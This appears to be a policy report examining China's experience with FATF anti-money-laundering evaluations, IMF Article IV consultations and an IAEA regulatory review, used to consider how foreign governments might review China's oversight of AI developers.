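# China's record in international peer review and what it implies for reviewing Chinese AI oversight

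## What is international peer review, and how does it differ from inspection?

In international peer review, states examine one another's laws and institutions against a shared standard. Governments use it in fields as varied as foreign aid, banking and nuclear safety. China has undergone peer review of its money laundering controls and its nuclear regulator, and it holds similar consultations on its economy regularly.

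That experience is relevant to how foreign governments might get some assurance about China's supervision of the companies that build its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They could ask Beijing to let outside experts review its regulators, or to let inspectors into the laboratories. Beijing would probably be more willing to accept the review, but this is a guess. Better evidence comes from fields where China has already had to respond to both kinds of request.

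### Review, inspection and the regime

*Peer Review*, Fabrizio Pagani's paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines the practice as the "systematic examination and assessment" of a state's performance by other states, meant to help it improve. That is slightly too narrow for China's case, because international civil servants do much of the work in one of the relevant review processes. Peer review is better defined here as an assessment of a state's laws and institutions against a shared standard, carried out by or with experts from other states and without power to compel.

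When members of the OECD's aid committee review one another's programmes, the OECD does not sanction a government that ignores the recommendations. A review can still change what the government does. *Peer reviews*, an academic chapter on OECD practice, describes two ways this happens: officials learn by comparing themselves with their peers, or pressure from peers and the public pushes them to comply.

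Inspection gives outsiders the right, under a treaty or agreement, to access a site, a record or a system and check facts for themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body of the United Nations system, conducts both inspections and peer reviews. Its safeguards inspectors go into plants to verify that nuclear material is where it should be, while its safety reviewers advise governments on how well they regulate. At the end of a two-week safety review in China in July 2010, the IAEA (2010) described the mission as a peer review and "not an inspection, nor an audit".

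The experts visited a nuclear power plant, a research reactor, a fuel cycle facility and several other sites to observe Chinese regulators at work. An expert who follows a government inspector around a reactor is assessing the inspector's training, powers and workload, and considers the state of the reactor only as a sign of how well the regulator does its job. This is regime-level review, which examines how a state regulates an activity rather than checking the companies or facilities it regulates. In AI, the equivalent would be a review of the laws, regulators, filings, tests and standards through which China supervises developers.

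### Three regimes that cover China

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets the global standard against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. Its members must undergo evaluation. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a process of up to 18 months in which experts from other countries rate a country's technical compliance and effectiveness. The technical compliance ratings measure whether its laws and powers meet each of FATF's 40 Recommendations, on four levels from compliant to non-compliant. The effectiveness ratings measure how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes and four levels from high to low. Effectiveness is now the main component because FATF learned from experience that "having the laws in the books is not enough".

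The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires members to consult it. Under Article IV, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Bretton Woods and Related Agreements Act* (1985), each member must supply the information the IMF needs to oversee exchange rate policies and must consult on those policies when asked. The resulting Article IV consultation also covers budgets, interest rates and banks. IMF staff carry it out and write a report for an Executive Board representing the member states. This is peer review only in a loose sense, because other governments take part at the end, through the Board. Still, under the IMF's *Decision on Bilateral and Multilateral Surveillance* (2012), one purpose of the assessments is to "enable other members to discuss these policy choices with that member", which is close to what Pagani meant by peer review.

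The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) assesses a country's regulation of nuclear and radiation safety only at that country's invitation. Chinese authorities requested the 2010 mission. The IAEA assembled 22 experts from 15 countries, led by the United Kingdom's chief nuclear inspector, and they assessed China's system against the agency's safety standards.

### Six points of comparison

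These regimes differ in who starts the review, what reviewers may see, who writes the report, who decides whether to publish it, how the state can reply, and what happens after a bad result.

| | FATF mutual evaluation | IMF Article IV consultation | IAEA regulatory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | FATF, on a schedule for all members | The IMF, under a treaty duty, in principle every year | The state, by request |
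| What reviewers may see | Laws, data and case studies, with redactions if necessary; private meetings with firms | Economic data, but not the affairs of particular people or firms | The regulator's rules and practice, including its work at facilities |
| Who writes the report | Assessors from other countries; the members adopt it | IMF staff; the Board discusses it | A team of foreign experts |
| Who decides on publication | FATF, which publishes every evaluation | The state, though the IMF presumes consent | The 2010 announcement gave main findings; the full report was for China |
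| How the state can reply | Comments on drafts, a meeting with the assessors, a statement to the members | Its views inside the report and a statement beside it | Discussion with the team; the 2010 announcement mentions no formal reply |
| What follows a bad result | Closer monitoring, then public warnings and possible suspension | Advice and persuasion | Recommendations |

FATF members mostly cannot choose when they are reviewed, unlike states that invite a review. Under FATF's procedures (FATF, 2024), the Plenary, the meeting of all members, sets the order of evaluations. It considers first the time since the last one, ideally between five and 11 years, and then risk and the size of the economy. A member may volunteer for an earlier slot but has no say over who the assessors are. FATF's *Global Assessment Calendar* listed June 2026 as the possible date of the next visit to China and February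 2027 for the Plenary's discussion.

FATF gives its assessors the most access. They can ask for documents and data, and they can meet banks and other private bodies without officials present if they fear that officials would inhibit the conversation. Other governments also tell them how well the country cooperates across borders. The country may redact documents where necessary, but it has to prove that its system works, so assessors who have seen too little evidence have no reason to give it a good mark. The IMF has a right to a long list of national statistics, from gold holdings to price indices. But Article VIII of the IMF treaty lets members withhold detail that would disclose "the affairs of individuals or corporations".

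No reviewed state writes its own report, even though the reviewing bodies depend on their members. FATF assessors decide the text and the ratings they propose, and only a consensus of the other members in Plenary can overrule them. The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) forbids staff to negotiate the report with the country or, with a few exceptions, to show the country drafts. Staff must, however, check the wording that describes the government's own views with the government.

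A reviewed state has the most control over publication at the IMF and the least at FATF. FATF publishes all evaluations, ordinarily within six weeks of adoption if nobody raises a serious concern about quality. The IMF's *Transparency Policy Information Sheet for Country Authorities* calls publication "voluntary but presumed". The IMF treats a member's silence as consent, and if a member objects, the IMF discloses the objection publicly. Members seldom object. According to the IMF's *Key Trends in Implementing the Fund's Transparency Policy*, 95 percent of the documents that the Board considered in 2023 had been published by June 2024, a figure that covers policy papers as well as country reports. China agreed to publish the staff report for its latest consultation, which the Board concluded in February 2026 (IMF 2026).

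The IMF lets a member that agrees to publish its report delete material that could soon disrupt markets, or that would reveal the government's plans too early and undermine them, but not material that is merely politically sensitive. The member also has a right of reply, so it can have its disagreement recorded in or beside the report. The IMF tells staff to remind governments of this right when views differ widely, and the government's statement then appears alongside the report. In a FATF review, the country can dispute findings earlier. It has four weeks to comment on the first draft, comments again on the second, meets the assessors face to face at least nine weeks before the Plenary, and makes an opening statement there.

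Peer reviews vary most in their consequences. The IMF relies on "continuous dialogue and persuasion". Of the five principles it sets for members' policies, only the ban on manipulating exchange rates for unfair advantage is an obligation. The other four are recommendations, and ignoring one creates no presumption that a member has broken the treaty.

FATF puts more pressure on countries to comply. Countries have three years after an evaluation to fix the problems it found, and FATF (2022) warns that those that fail face automatic measures under procedures last amended in June 2026. Most countries report on their own progress at the end of the three years. Those whose systems need major improvements go into enhanced follow-up, in which experts from other members analyse their progress and the Plenary has to approve the analysis. If a member still falls short, FATF sends a high-level mission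 to meet ministers, may then declare publicly that the member is insufficiently in compliance, and can consider suspending its membership. In the worst cases, including those of non-members, it can ask governments to have their banks treat business with the country as riskier, or to apply countermeasures. FATF cannot order a parliament to change a law, but it can put so much pressure on a country to do so that its evaluations are near the limit of what "without power to compel" can sensibly cover.

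### What the state gives up, and what outsiders learn

Even so, a FATF evaluation requires a state to give up less sovereignty than an inspection does. Normally, five or six assessors visit for nine or ten days of meetings, which the procedures favour holding in one place to save travelling time. The host provides the team's office and is responsible for keeping listening devices out of the room. The evidence is largely what officials have prepared and chosen to present, and any dispute is about whether a system is good enough. Governments can argue about that for years without anyone accusing them of breaking a treaty. An inspector has a right of entry and may find that a state's declaration was false. That finding is much harder to dispute, and the state has less control over who learns of it and when.

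Reciprocity also makes review easier to accept. Every FATF member must supply experts to evaluate other members, and those that have not contributed their share by June 2031 will have to pay for the shortfall. A government under review can expect to review its reviewers later. Inspection treaties can be reciprocal too, but reciprocity is worth less to a state that thinks it has more secrets to lose than the other side.

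The features that make peer review tolerable also limit what reviewers can find out. FATF fixes the dates of a visit at least seven months ahead, which leaves plenty of time to tidy up. Half a dozen people cannot test the controls of individual banks across an economy as large as China's in two weeks, so they look at statistics, case studies and interviews instead. FATF's burden of proof and private meetings make it harder for a government simply to assert that all is well, but assessors still cannot open a bank's books on their own authority.

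An inspector who finds one site in order learns little about other sites, or about whether the national regulator would have noticed a problem. The regulator's ability to notice problems may matter more in a large and fast-changing industry, and peer review is better suited to assessing it. Foreign reviewers of Chinese AI oversight could ask how many people a regulator has to read companies' filings, what those people check, and how often they reject one. But confirming that a laboratory ran the tests described in its filing would require access to the laboratory's own records.

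## What did FATF evaluations find in China, and how did China respond?

FATF has completed two evaluations of China, in 2007 and 2019, and should finish a third in 2027. It put China in enhanced follow-up after both completed evaluations. China accepted most of the 2019 criticism and has since changed many of the deficient laws, though some changes took more than five years.

### How an evaluation works

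A country under evaluation first assesses itself. Officials describe their laws under each of the 40 Recommendations and collect evidence that the system works, such as conviction statistics and case files. They also give the assessors a national risk assessment, the government's study of how criminals and terrorists move money. China finished its study just before the assessors arrived in July 2018, according to FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2019), the full report on the second evaluation.

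After the visit, the state can contest the draft report and its ratings up to the Plenary. By then it is hard to get a rating changed, because a single government that sides with the assessors can block the change.

FATF now reviews reports for quality and consistency between adopting and publishing them, in addition to its earlier checks. At its June 2026 Plenary, it adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye but scheduled publication for September or October to allow for this review (FATF, 2026). Each country in the current round also receives a list of the most important actions to take, with deadlines.

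During follow-up, a state that has changed its laws since its evaluation can ask for a better rating. China has gone through this process three times since 2019 and has not always received the better rating.

### The 2007 evaluation

China became a full member of FATF in 2007, the year of its first evaluation. The assessors found it compliant with 8 of the 40 Recommendations, largely compliant with 11, partially compliant with 13 and non-compliant with 8, so it fell short on more than half. FATF put China in enhanced follow-up and released it in 2012.

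China did not have to fix everything to leave follow-up, because that round only required a country to bring a group of central Recommendations close to largely compliant. The group excluded the rules for estate agents, lawyers and other non-financial businesses, which were still among the weakest parts of China's system when assessors returned in 2018. FATF also revised its standard in 2012 and began to rate effectiveness separately, so the 2007 and 2019 ratings are not directly comparable.

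### What the assessors found in 2019

FATF commissioned IMF staff to lead the second evaluation, and the team included reviewers from the United States and Britain. Its visit to China went ahead from 9 to 27 July 2018, although the trade war between the United States and China had begun in earnest three days earlier, when each side's first large tariffs took effect.

The assessors went to Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen and interviewed more than 900 people from over 100 institutions, according to *FATF Publishes Mutual Evaluation Report on Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorist Financing Measures*, the People's Bank of China's public response. That is about 60 people per working day over the three-week visit, so the assessors must have met many of them in groups. The visit was long by FATF's standards, but the team needed the time because China's banks alone held about 252 trillion yuan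 in assets. The evaluation left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

FATF gave China no "high" ratings for effectiveness. It gave three "substantial", four "moderate" and four "low" ratings, according to *China's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019), a summary released with the report on 17 April 2019.

| Outcome | Rating | What the assessors found |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding risk and coordinating policy | Substantial | Strong coordination across 23 departments, but too little attention to how criminals launder money |
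| International cooperation | Moderate | Slow handling of foreign requests, and too few data on results |
| Supervision | Moderate | An almost exclusive focus on the financial sector |
| Preventive measures by businesses | Low | Banks that knew their duties but not their risks; no effective measures in non-financial businesses |
| Transparency of ownership | Low | Legal gaps that helped people hide their control of companies |
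| Use of financial intelligence | Moderate | An intelligence unit in three parts, without full access to one another's data |
| Investigating money laundering | Moderate | Skilled police who pursued the original crime more than the laundering |
| Confiscation | Substantial | Active pursuit of criminal proceeds, in court and by administrative means |
| Prosecuting terrorist financing | Substantial | Working institutions and a rising number of convictions |
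| Blocking terrorists' funds | Low | Incomplete and slow enforcement of United Nations (UN) sanctions |
| Blocking funds for weapons proliferation | Low | Much the same gaps in enforcing UN sanctions |

Several of these failings were connected. To know whose money it is handling, a bank has to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Chinese law required only banks and similar businesses to collect that information, as part of their checks on customers, and those checks had gaps. Foreign investigators who asked China who owned or controlled a company often could not get an answer.

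FATF expects states to regulate estate agents, lawyers, accountants and dealers in precious metals because they can help criminals launder money. It calls them designated non-financial businesses and professions. China had hardly started to regulate them for this purpose, and FATF concluded that the central bank, the main supervisor, had "little to no understanding" of the risks in these businesses.

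Some of the criticism was politically awkward. FATF expects banks to take extra care with politically exposed persons, meaning senior officials and those close to them, because they have more opportunity to take bribes. China's rules did not require this for its own officials. FATF thought this gap particularly noteworthy because corruption was a major source of criminal money in China and state-owned companies dominated much of the economy. FATF also told China to review whether its financial intelligence unit, which is part of the central bank, had enough operational independence.

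UN sanctions require states to freeze the assets of listed people and organisations without delay. China required financial institutions and certain other businesses to freeze these assets, but no law prohibited anyone else from giving money to a listed person. The freezing rules did not cover every kind of asset, and new UN listings took too long to take effect.

On technical compliance, the assessors rated China compliant with 7 Recommendations, largely compliant with 15, partially compliant with 12 and non-compliant with 6.

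### How close China came to referral

A country that does badly enough in its evaluation can be put on one of FATF's public lists of countries with weak controls, usually called the grey list and the black list. FATF first refers the country to a review group, and the country then normally has a year to make improvements before FATF considers listing it. The procedures for FATF's fourth round, which included China's 2019 evaluation, set four numerical tests for referral, and meeting any one of them was enough.

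| Test in the fourth round | Threshold | China in 2019 | Short of the threshold by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant | 20 of 40 | 18 | 2 |
| The same ratings on six central Recommendations | 3 of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Outcomes rated moderate or low, at least two of them low | 9 of 11 | 8, four of them low | 1 |
| Outcomes rated low | 6 of 11 | 4 | 2 |

China met none of the tests for referral, but it was one rating away from meeting two of them. It fell short on two of the six central Recommendations, those on the money laundering offence and terrorism sanctions, and failing a third would have led to referral. The other four cover the terrorist financing offence, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions. China would also have been referred if its rating for any one of risk and coordination, confiscation or prosecuting terrorist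 financing had been moderate instead of substantial.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, has argued that China deserved referral, but China did not qualify on its published ratings. Anyone making that argument would need to show either that the assessors were too generous or that FATF should have used its discretion, since members could also nominate a country because of specific risks it posed.

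There is some evidence that the assessors were generous to China. They gave it a substantial rating for understanding its risks and coordinating policy, yet the same report describes the central bank's understanding of risk as "inadequate" overall and says that this weakness harmed several other parts of the system. The assessors could argue that the rating also covers coordination between departments, which they thought was strong, and that China had a good grasp of the threats its own study described. Their rating was reasonable, but a moderate one would have been too.

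The argument for using discretion is that weak controls in a banking system as large as China's can do more damage abroad than worse controls in a small one. But FATF's numerical tests exist partly to keep members from picking targets for political reasons, and a US nomination of China during a trade war would have looked political. The think tank has a fair point about how narrowly China escaped, but its point about whether FATF departed from its own rules is weaker.

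### How far the assessors relied on official accounts

The rating for prosecuting terrorist financing, which could by itself have led to China's referral, relied heavily on information from the Chinese state. FATF wrote in its summary that China "faces a serious threat from terrorism". It cited 75 incidents and 545 deaths that China had registered from 2011 to 2016. It described Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live, as the main area of conflict, and said that a group called the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement operated from there.

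China's analysis of terrorist financing came mainly from the ministries responsible for state security and the police, and from the central bank. The assessors noted that it was largely qualitative. They cited an outside source, the security consultancy Soufan Group, for at least one claim, that around 60 people a year had left China to fight in Syria and Iraq. They acknowledged that other estimates went as high as 300. The assessors visited three cities, none of them in Xinjiang.

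Others have disputed parts of this account. In 2020 the United States removed the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement from one of its terrorism lists, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. China objected, and the group remained on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's counter-terrorism laws relied on vague, broad concepts and that the authorities had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang. China rejected the findings as disinformation.

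The assessors gave China credit in the rating for the rise in prosecutions and convictions since its 2015 counter-terrorism law. More convictions are a sign of success only if the people convicted really did finance terrorism. Under FATF's method, assessors judge whether a state detects and punishes terrorist financing, but they have little scope to judge whether it defines terrorism fairly. They may have examined individual cases more carefully than the summary suggests, but they would still have depended on the police and prosecutors to choose and explain those cases.

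The assessors were less trusting elsewhere, and criticised China's national risk assessment for concentrating on the crimes that produce dirty money and neglecting how criminals launder it. They also noted that the central bank relied largely on information from the banks to judge the risks at each one. Officials could not produce enough data to show that the system for international cooperation worked, and China got only a moderate rating in that area.

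So the assessors could challenge the government where they had a standard to measure it against, or where a lack of evidence counted against it. They had much less basis for a challenge when the security services held the evidence. Foreign reviewers could expect the same difficulty with any part of Chinese AI oversight that the security services run.

### What China said about the findings

The People's Bank of China posted its response within days of the FATF report's publication and attached the report. The bank listed many of the main failings, including the lack of supervision of non-financial businesses, poor information on beneficial owners and gaps in enforcing UN sanctions. It also said that FATF's recommendations would help China improve.

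The bank made one mild objection, writing that "improperness is inevitable in some aspects" because members have different legal systems and cultures and because the procedure and timetable have limits. It did not specify which aspects. It promised to draw on "appropriate recommendations" in the light of China's national conditions, which left Beijing free to reject any it considered inappropriate.

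The bank was more selective about what it passed on. Its response left out all of the ratings, including China's four "low" ratings, and did not mention the missing rules on China's own officials. The bank said that financial institutions had a "full understanding" of their obligations, but the assessors had called that understanding satisfactory and added that the institutions did not understand their risks well enough. The assessors had also advised a review of the independence of the financial intelligence unit, which is part of the bank. The bank presented this as advice to improve the unit's working procedures.

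This is a normal way for a government department to respond to a mixed evaluation, and readers could check the summary against the attachment. It also falls far short of rejecting the evaluation. If Chinese officials objected more strongly, they probably did so in their comments on the drafts or in the Plenary, and FATF does not publish either. The public record therefore shows how China behaved once the text was final, but little about how hard it contested the text before then.

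### What China had fixed by 2022

China had three years, until February 2022, to correct its technical shortcomings. FATF adopted follow-up reports on China in October 2020, October 2021 and November 2022.

| | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 6 |
| October 2021 | 9 | 22 | 3 | 6 |
| November 2022 | 9 | 22 | 5 | 4 |

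China halved the number of Recommendations on which it fell short, from 18 to 9, but it fixed the easier problems first. In October 2021 it still had six non-compliant ratings, as many as in 2019, and all the net progress had come from Recommendations already rated partially compliant. One likely reason is that the central bank could tighten the rules for banks it already supervised, but needed new laws or help from other ministries to regulate lawyers and estate agents.

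For the last of these reports, FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2022), Patrícia Godinho Silva, a legal adviser at Portugal's central bank, analysed China's progress on three Recommendations. She looked only at the law, because this kind of follow-up does not reassess effectiveness.

China moved from non-compliant to partially compliant on company ownership. Businesses on the market register now had to report their beneficial owners or face penalties. China still had no measures for bearer shares, which belong to whoever physically holds the certificate, or for nominees who hold shares or directorships on someone else's behalf.

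China responded in the same way on proliferation sanctions. It wrote new procedures for unfreezing assets and for asking the UN to remove names from its lists, and it required government departments to apply the sanctions. But the measures still did not cover every sector, and the penalties were still not a sufficient deterrent.

FATF refused to raise China's rating on terrorism sanctions above partially compliant. China had cited procedures that its foreign ministry issued in March 2022 and working rules from that April. FATF welcomed both, but neither provided a legal basis for freezing assets without delay or prohibited people and companies in general from making funds available to those on the sanctions list. The assessors had identified both faults in 2019.

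China was still non-compliant with four Recommendations. Three covered the checks that non-financial businesses make on customers, their other preventive duties and their supervision. The fourth covered the ownership of trusts and similar legal arrangements. China was only partially compliant on its treatment of politically exposed persons, on penalties and on the three Recommendations that Godinho Silva had examined.

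China had missed the three-year target, and FATF kept it in enhanced follow-up. Under the fourth-round rules, eight ratings below largely compliant were enough to put a country there, and China still had nine. China had to do more reporting, but FATF announced no tougher measure in the report.

### New laws before the third evaluation

The larger legal changes came with China's revised Anti-Money Laundering Law, which took effect on 1 January 2025, almost six years after FATF adopted its report. Article 64 places duties on property developers and estate agents, on dealers in precious metals and gems, and on accountants, lawyers and notaries when they do certain kinds of work for clients. This directly addresses the criticism of non-financial businesses, at least on paper.

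*Latest AML rules to lift security* (Zhou and Ouyang, 2026) describes new sanctions rules that the central bank and seven other departments issued in January 2026. The rules took effect on 16 February and apply to all entities and individuals, who must immediately stop providing funds or services to anyone on the sanctions lists and promptly restrict transfers. Financial institutions may not warn the person first. Each of these provisions corresponds to a fault that FATF found in 2019 and again in 2022.

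FATF's pressure was very probably one of the causes, because the match is close and the timing fits. The central bank made full preparation for the evaluation one of its key tasks for 2026. Bai Wenxi, a Chinese business analyst whom Zhou and Ouyang quote, said the rules would help China prepare.

The rules also extend the state's powers. The UN draws up one of the three lists, a Chinese counter-terrorism body draws up another, and the central bank can add organisations and people with a high risk of money laundering to the third. FATF requires states to be able to freeze terrorists' assets on their own initiative. Beijing can therefore meet an international standard while gaining a faster way to block funds to people it considers dangerous, which critics of its policy in Xinjiang will not see as an improvement.

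### The third evaluation and the American comparison

In February 2025, FATF's members decided that the IMF would again lead the evaluation, according to the People's Bank of China's *Chinese Delegation Attends the Second Plenary of the FATF-XXXIV* (2025). FATF's regional partner bodies for the Asia-Pacific and Eurasia are also involved.

Neither FATF nor the central bank appears to have said publicly whether the visit tentatively scheduled for June 2026 took place. Visits can happen later than listed. FATF's *Calendrier d'évaluations*, the French version of its calendar, listed February 2026 for the visit to the United States, which happened in March. *央行反洗钱局：推动反洗钱落地见效，聚焦风险突出重点领域* (齐, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, offers the best recent clue. At a forum held by a Fudan University research centre in November, an official from the central bank's anti-money laundering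 bureau described 2026 as the year when preparations for the evaluation entered the "sprint" stage. That could refer to a visit still to come or to the final months before the Plenary.

If the assessors did come in June, China should soon have its last chance to contest their findings before the Plenary, at a face-to-face meeting on the draft. For a Plenary in February 2027, that meeting would take place by around mid-December 2026, and FATF would probably publish the report in the spring or early summer of 2027. The report will be the first to test whether China's new laws work in practice, and estate agents and lawyers have had little time to get used to the ones that apply to them.

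FATF rated China low on transparency of ownership in 2019 and placed it in enhanced follow-up. It has just evaluated the United States too, based on a visit in March (FATF, 2026). *FATF US evaluation 2026*, an article by the offshore finance writer Pycraft (2026), reports that the United States received the same rating and follow-up.

China has since begun to require companies to report their owners, while the US Treasury in 2025 exempted American companies from a similar requirement under the Corporate Transparency Act. China could therefore get a better rating than the United States on ownership in 2027, if the assessors find that China's register is accurate and that investigators use it. The American result makes it harder for Beijing to argue that FATF gives bad ratings only to China.

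## How has China handled the IMF's regular consultations?

China has let the IMF publish its staff's criticism of China for most of the past two decades. The exception came during a dispute over exchange rates, when China had no consultation in 2007 or 2008 and then kept the 2009 staff report private. China has agreed to publication since 2010, including in February 2026, when IMF staff estimated that its currency was undervalued by about 16 percent. Outsiders can follow these disagreements more closely than those over FATF's evaluations, because the IMF publishes China's objections alongside its own findings.

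### How a consultation works

The latest consultation began with talks in Beijing and Shanghai from 1 to 10 December 2025, according to the IMF's published documents, *People's Republic of China* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, also held high-level meetings. Zhengxin Zhang, who represents China on the Executive Board, joined the official meetings.

IMF teams have often tried to see more of the country. In 2010 they went to Lanzhou, in the less developed west, and met property developers and local government investment companies as well as officials. Nigel Chalk, who then led the China team, said in the IMF's *Transcript of Conference Call on China's Article IV Staff Report* (2010) that local finance officials could give quite a different picture from the central government's.

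Staff write their report after returning to headquarters, and in this case they finished it on 28 January 2026. Many of its policy sections end with a passage headed "Authorities' Views", in which staff describe where Chinese officials agreed or disagreed with them.

The Board discussed the report on 13 February but gave no ratings. The chair summarised the discussion, and the IMF sent the summary to the Chinese government.

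Governments can ask for deletions before a report is published, but they seldom do. *China Agrees to Release IMF Article IV Report* (McIntosh, 2010) put the share of published reports with deletions at about 10 percent. The IMF did not reveal which ones, so readers could not tell whether a particular report was complete.

With China's consent, the IMF released the documents on 18 February, five days after the Board meeting. Most of China's objections are in the last document, a seven-page statement by Zhang.

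### The dispute over exchange-rate labels

China kept its currency, the renminbi, at a fixed rate to the dollar until July 2005. A weak currency makes a country's exports cheaper abroad, and the United States wanted the renminbi to rise. The IMF became involved in the dispute because its treaty bans members from manipulating exchange rates.

The IMF's staff reports on China became public in 2004. The IMF (2007) quoted three of them in a speech defending its record on China. In 2004, staff found little persuasive evidence that the renminbi was substantially undervalued. In 2005, they saw signs of "increased undervaluation", and in 2006 they concluded that the undervaluation had grown again and called for a significant appreciation.

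The 2006 report found that China's currency was undervalued. Chinese officials replied in the report that the right level for the currency was very hard to assess, and that a large rise could hurt employment and rural incomes. China published both the finding and its reply before relations broke down, and the IMF later cited the report as an example of good practice.

In June 2007 the Board adopted a new decision on how the IMF should examine members' policies. The guidance for applying it included labels such as "fundamental misalignment" for exchange rates that were far from their proper level. The decision made fundamental misalignment part of the test for currency manipulation, so a country that received the label would be one step closer to a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Beijing regarded the decision as an American ploy to enlist the IMF in the campaign for a stronger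 renminbi, according to City AM's June 2009 news report *IMF to begin discussions on its delayed review of China’s economy*.

The IMF's own list of consultations shows none with China in 2007 or 2008, as McIntosh found. City AM reported that China had "blocked the report since 2007" because of the new rules. IMF officials denied in the *Transcript of a Press Teleconference Call with International Monetary Fund Officials* (2009) that the Chinese authorities had blocked or vetoed the Board meeting. They attributed the delay to internal discussions about the labels, and then to the financial crisis that followed the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. They added that other members' consultations had been late for similar reasons.

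The crisis explains little of the delay. China had already gone without a consultation in 2007, and Lehman failed more than a year after the new decision. The delays to other members' consultations are better evidence for the IMF's explanation, because unworkable guidance would have caused trouble with any country that might receive a label.

Both accounts, however, trace the delay to the labels. They differ mainly over whether China stopped the process. Most likely, China objected so strongly that the IMF chose to wait until it had solved the problem, in which case China would not have needed a veto. The timing fits this explanation. The IMF team finished its visit on 10 June 2009, the IMF withdrew the labels later that month, and the Board discussed China on 8 July.

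The IMF said it had withdrawn the labels because they got in the way of candid assessments. City AM reported that many people saw the change as an attempt to mend relations with China. Both explanations could be true. By denying there had been a veto, the IMF also avoided having to say whether China had broken its treaty duty to consult.

### The report China withheld

Removing the label did not soften the staff's opinion, and in 2009 they described the renminbi as "substantially undervalued". According to the IMF's *Public Information Notice* (2009), some Directors supported the staff's view, while others stressed how difficult it was to judge exchange rates and thought any appreciation should be gradual.

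On 24 July 2009 IMF officials said that China was still deciding whether to publish the staff report. China decided against publication, according to McIntosh, and the report was still unpublished a year later. *Beijing injects voice into IMF's report*, a 2010 South China Morning Post column, claimed that Beijing had blocked publication for the previous four years. That is wrong, because the 2006 report is public and there were no consultations in 2007 or 2008 to report on.

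China's refusal to publish was not especially unusual. Members published 82 percent of their staff reports in 2008, and Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia were also on the IMF's latest list of those that had refused. The refusal also kept only part of the review private. China had agreed to the public notice, which showed the split among the Directors, and IMF officials told journalists what the staff had concluded, but the analysis behind that conclusion remained private.

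### What China published in 2010

China announced in June 2010 that it would return to a more flexible exchange rate, having stopped the renminbi's rise against the dollar in mid-2008. The Board discussed the new staff report on 26 July, and the IMF published it three days later with China's consent.

In the published version, staff judged the renminbi to be substantially below the level that economic fundamentals justified, but gave no figure. A journalist told Chalk that a footnote in an earlier draft had used three different methods to estimate the undervaluation, with results of 5, 15 and 27 percent. Chalk would not confirm that the footnote existed. McIntosh, drawing on American newspapers, reported that IMF staff had deleted a footnote with an estimate as high as 25 percent. The South China Morning Post column cited reports that Beijing had successfully argued for the deletion.

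Someone very probably did remove a footnote, since the journalist could say which paragraph it had followed. It is less clear who wanted it removed. An estimate of a currency's proper value could easily move markets, so the rules would have allowed China to ask for the deletion. Staff may also have had their own reasons, since Chalk said openly that he disliked precise estimates for an economy changing as fast as China's. The three estimates covered such a wide range that they would have supported almost any position. But another journalist on the call complained that it was unfair to China to call its currency substantially undervalued without saying by how much.

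Staff and officials also disagreed about China's current account surplus, which is roughly what a country earns from trade and foreign investments minus what it pays out. Two IMF models predicted that the surplus would rise to between 8 and 9 percent of GDP within two years, although staff assumed a smaller increase. Chinese officials expected it to settle at about 4 percent. The IMF published both forecasts, and a journalist who read the report noted that the undervaluation would be negligible if China's forecast proved accurate.

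China's forecast was closer than that of the IMF staff. The surplus fell below 3 percent of GDP in 2011 and stayed there until 2025. Staff could argue that this happened partly because the renminbi kept rising, as they had advised. Still, China's right of reply had put the more accurate forecast on the public record.

Chalk thought China agreed to publish because it considered the report balanced and felt that staff had described its views correctly. Domestic reforms, such as better pensions and health care, also caused much less disagreement than the currency. The missing figure and the new exchange-rate policy must have made consent easier too.

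### The record since 2004

The table lists each consultation under the year it belongs to, although the IMF concluded several recent ones early in the following year.

| Consultation | Held | Staff report published | What staff said about the renminbi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Yes | Yes | Little evidence of substantial undervaluation |
| 2005 | Yes | Yes | Increasingly undervalued |
| 2006 | Yes | Yes | Undervalued, and more so than in 2005 |
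| 2007 and 2008 | No | No report | |
| 2009 | Yes | No | Substantially undervalued |
| 2010 | Yes | Yes | Substantially undervalued, with no figure |
| 2011 to 2014 | Yes, every year | Yes | Undervalued |
| 2015 | Yes | Yes | No longer undervalued |
| 2016 to 2024 | Yes, every year | Yes | Should be more flexible |
| 2025 | Yes | Yes | Undervalued by about 16 percent |

IMF staff had good economic reasons to change their minds in 2015. China's surplus had fallen from about a tenth of GDP in 2007 to under 3 percent, and the renminbi had risen for years. The timing still looks convenient, because China wanted the renminbi to join the basket of currencies that determines the value of the IMF's reserve asset. The IMF admitted it shortly after the change, as the Gulf Times noted a decade later.

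### What staff found in the 2025 consultation

Staff worked out the 16 percent figure from the current account. Adjusted for the business cycle, China's surplus was 3.2 percent of GDP in 2025. A model that the IMF applies to many countries put China's appropriate surplus at 0.9 percent, which left a gap of 2.3 percentage points.

Staff then calculated how far the renminbi would have to rise to close the gap. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in the real exchange rate, which adjusts for differences in inflation between countries, would reduce the surplus by 0.14 percent of GDP. Dividing the 2.3 percent gap by 0.14 gives a rise of 16.4 percent. Because the gap was uncertain, staff gave a range of 12.1 to 20.7 percent.

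Two other IMF models, which assess the exchange rate directly, gave an undervaluation of only about 6 percent. Staff mentioned these results but based their assessment on the current account. China could therefore reasonably argue that the estimate depended heavily on the method.

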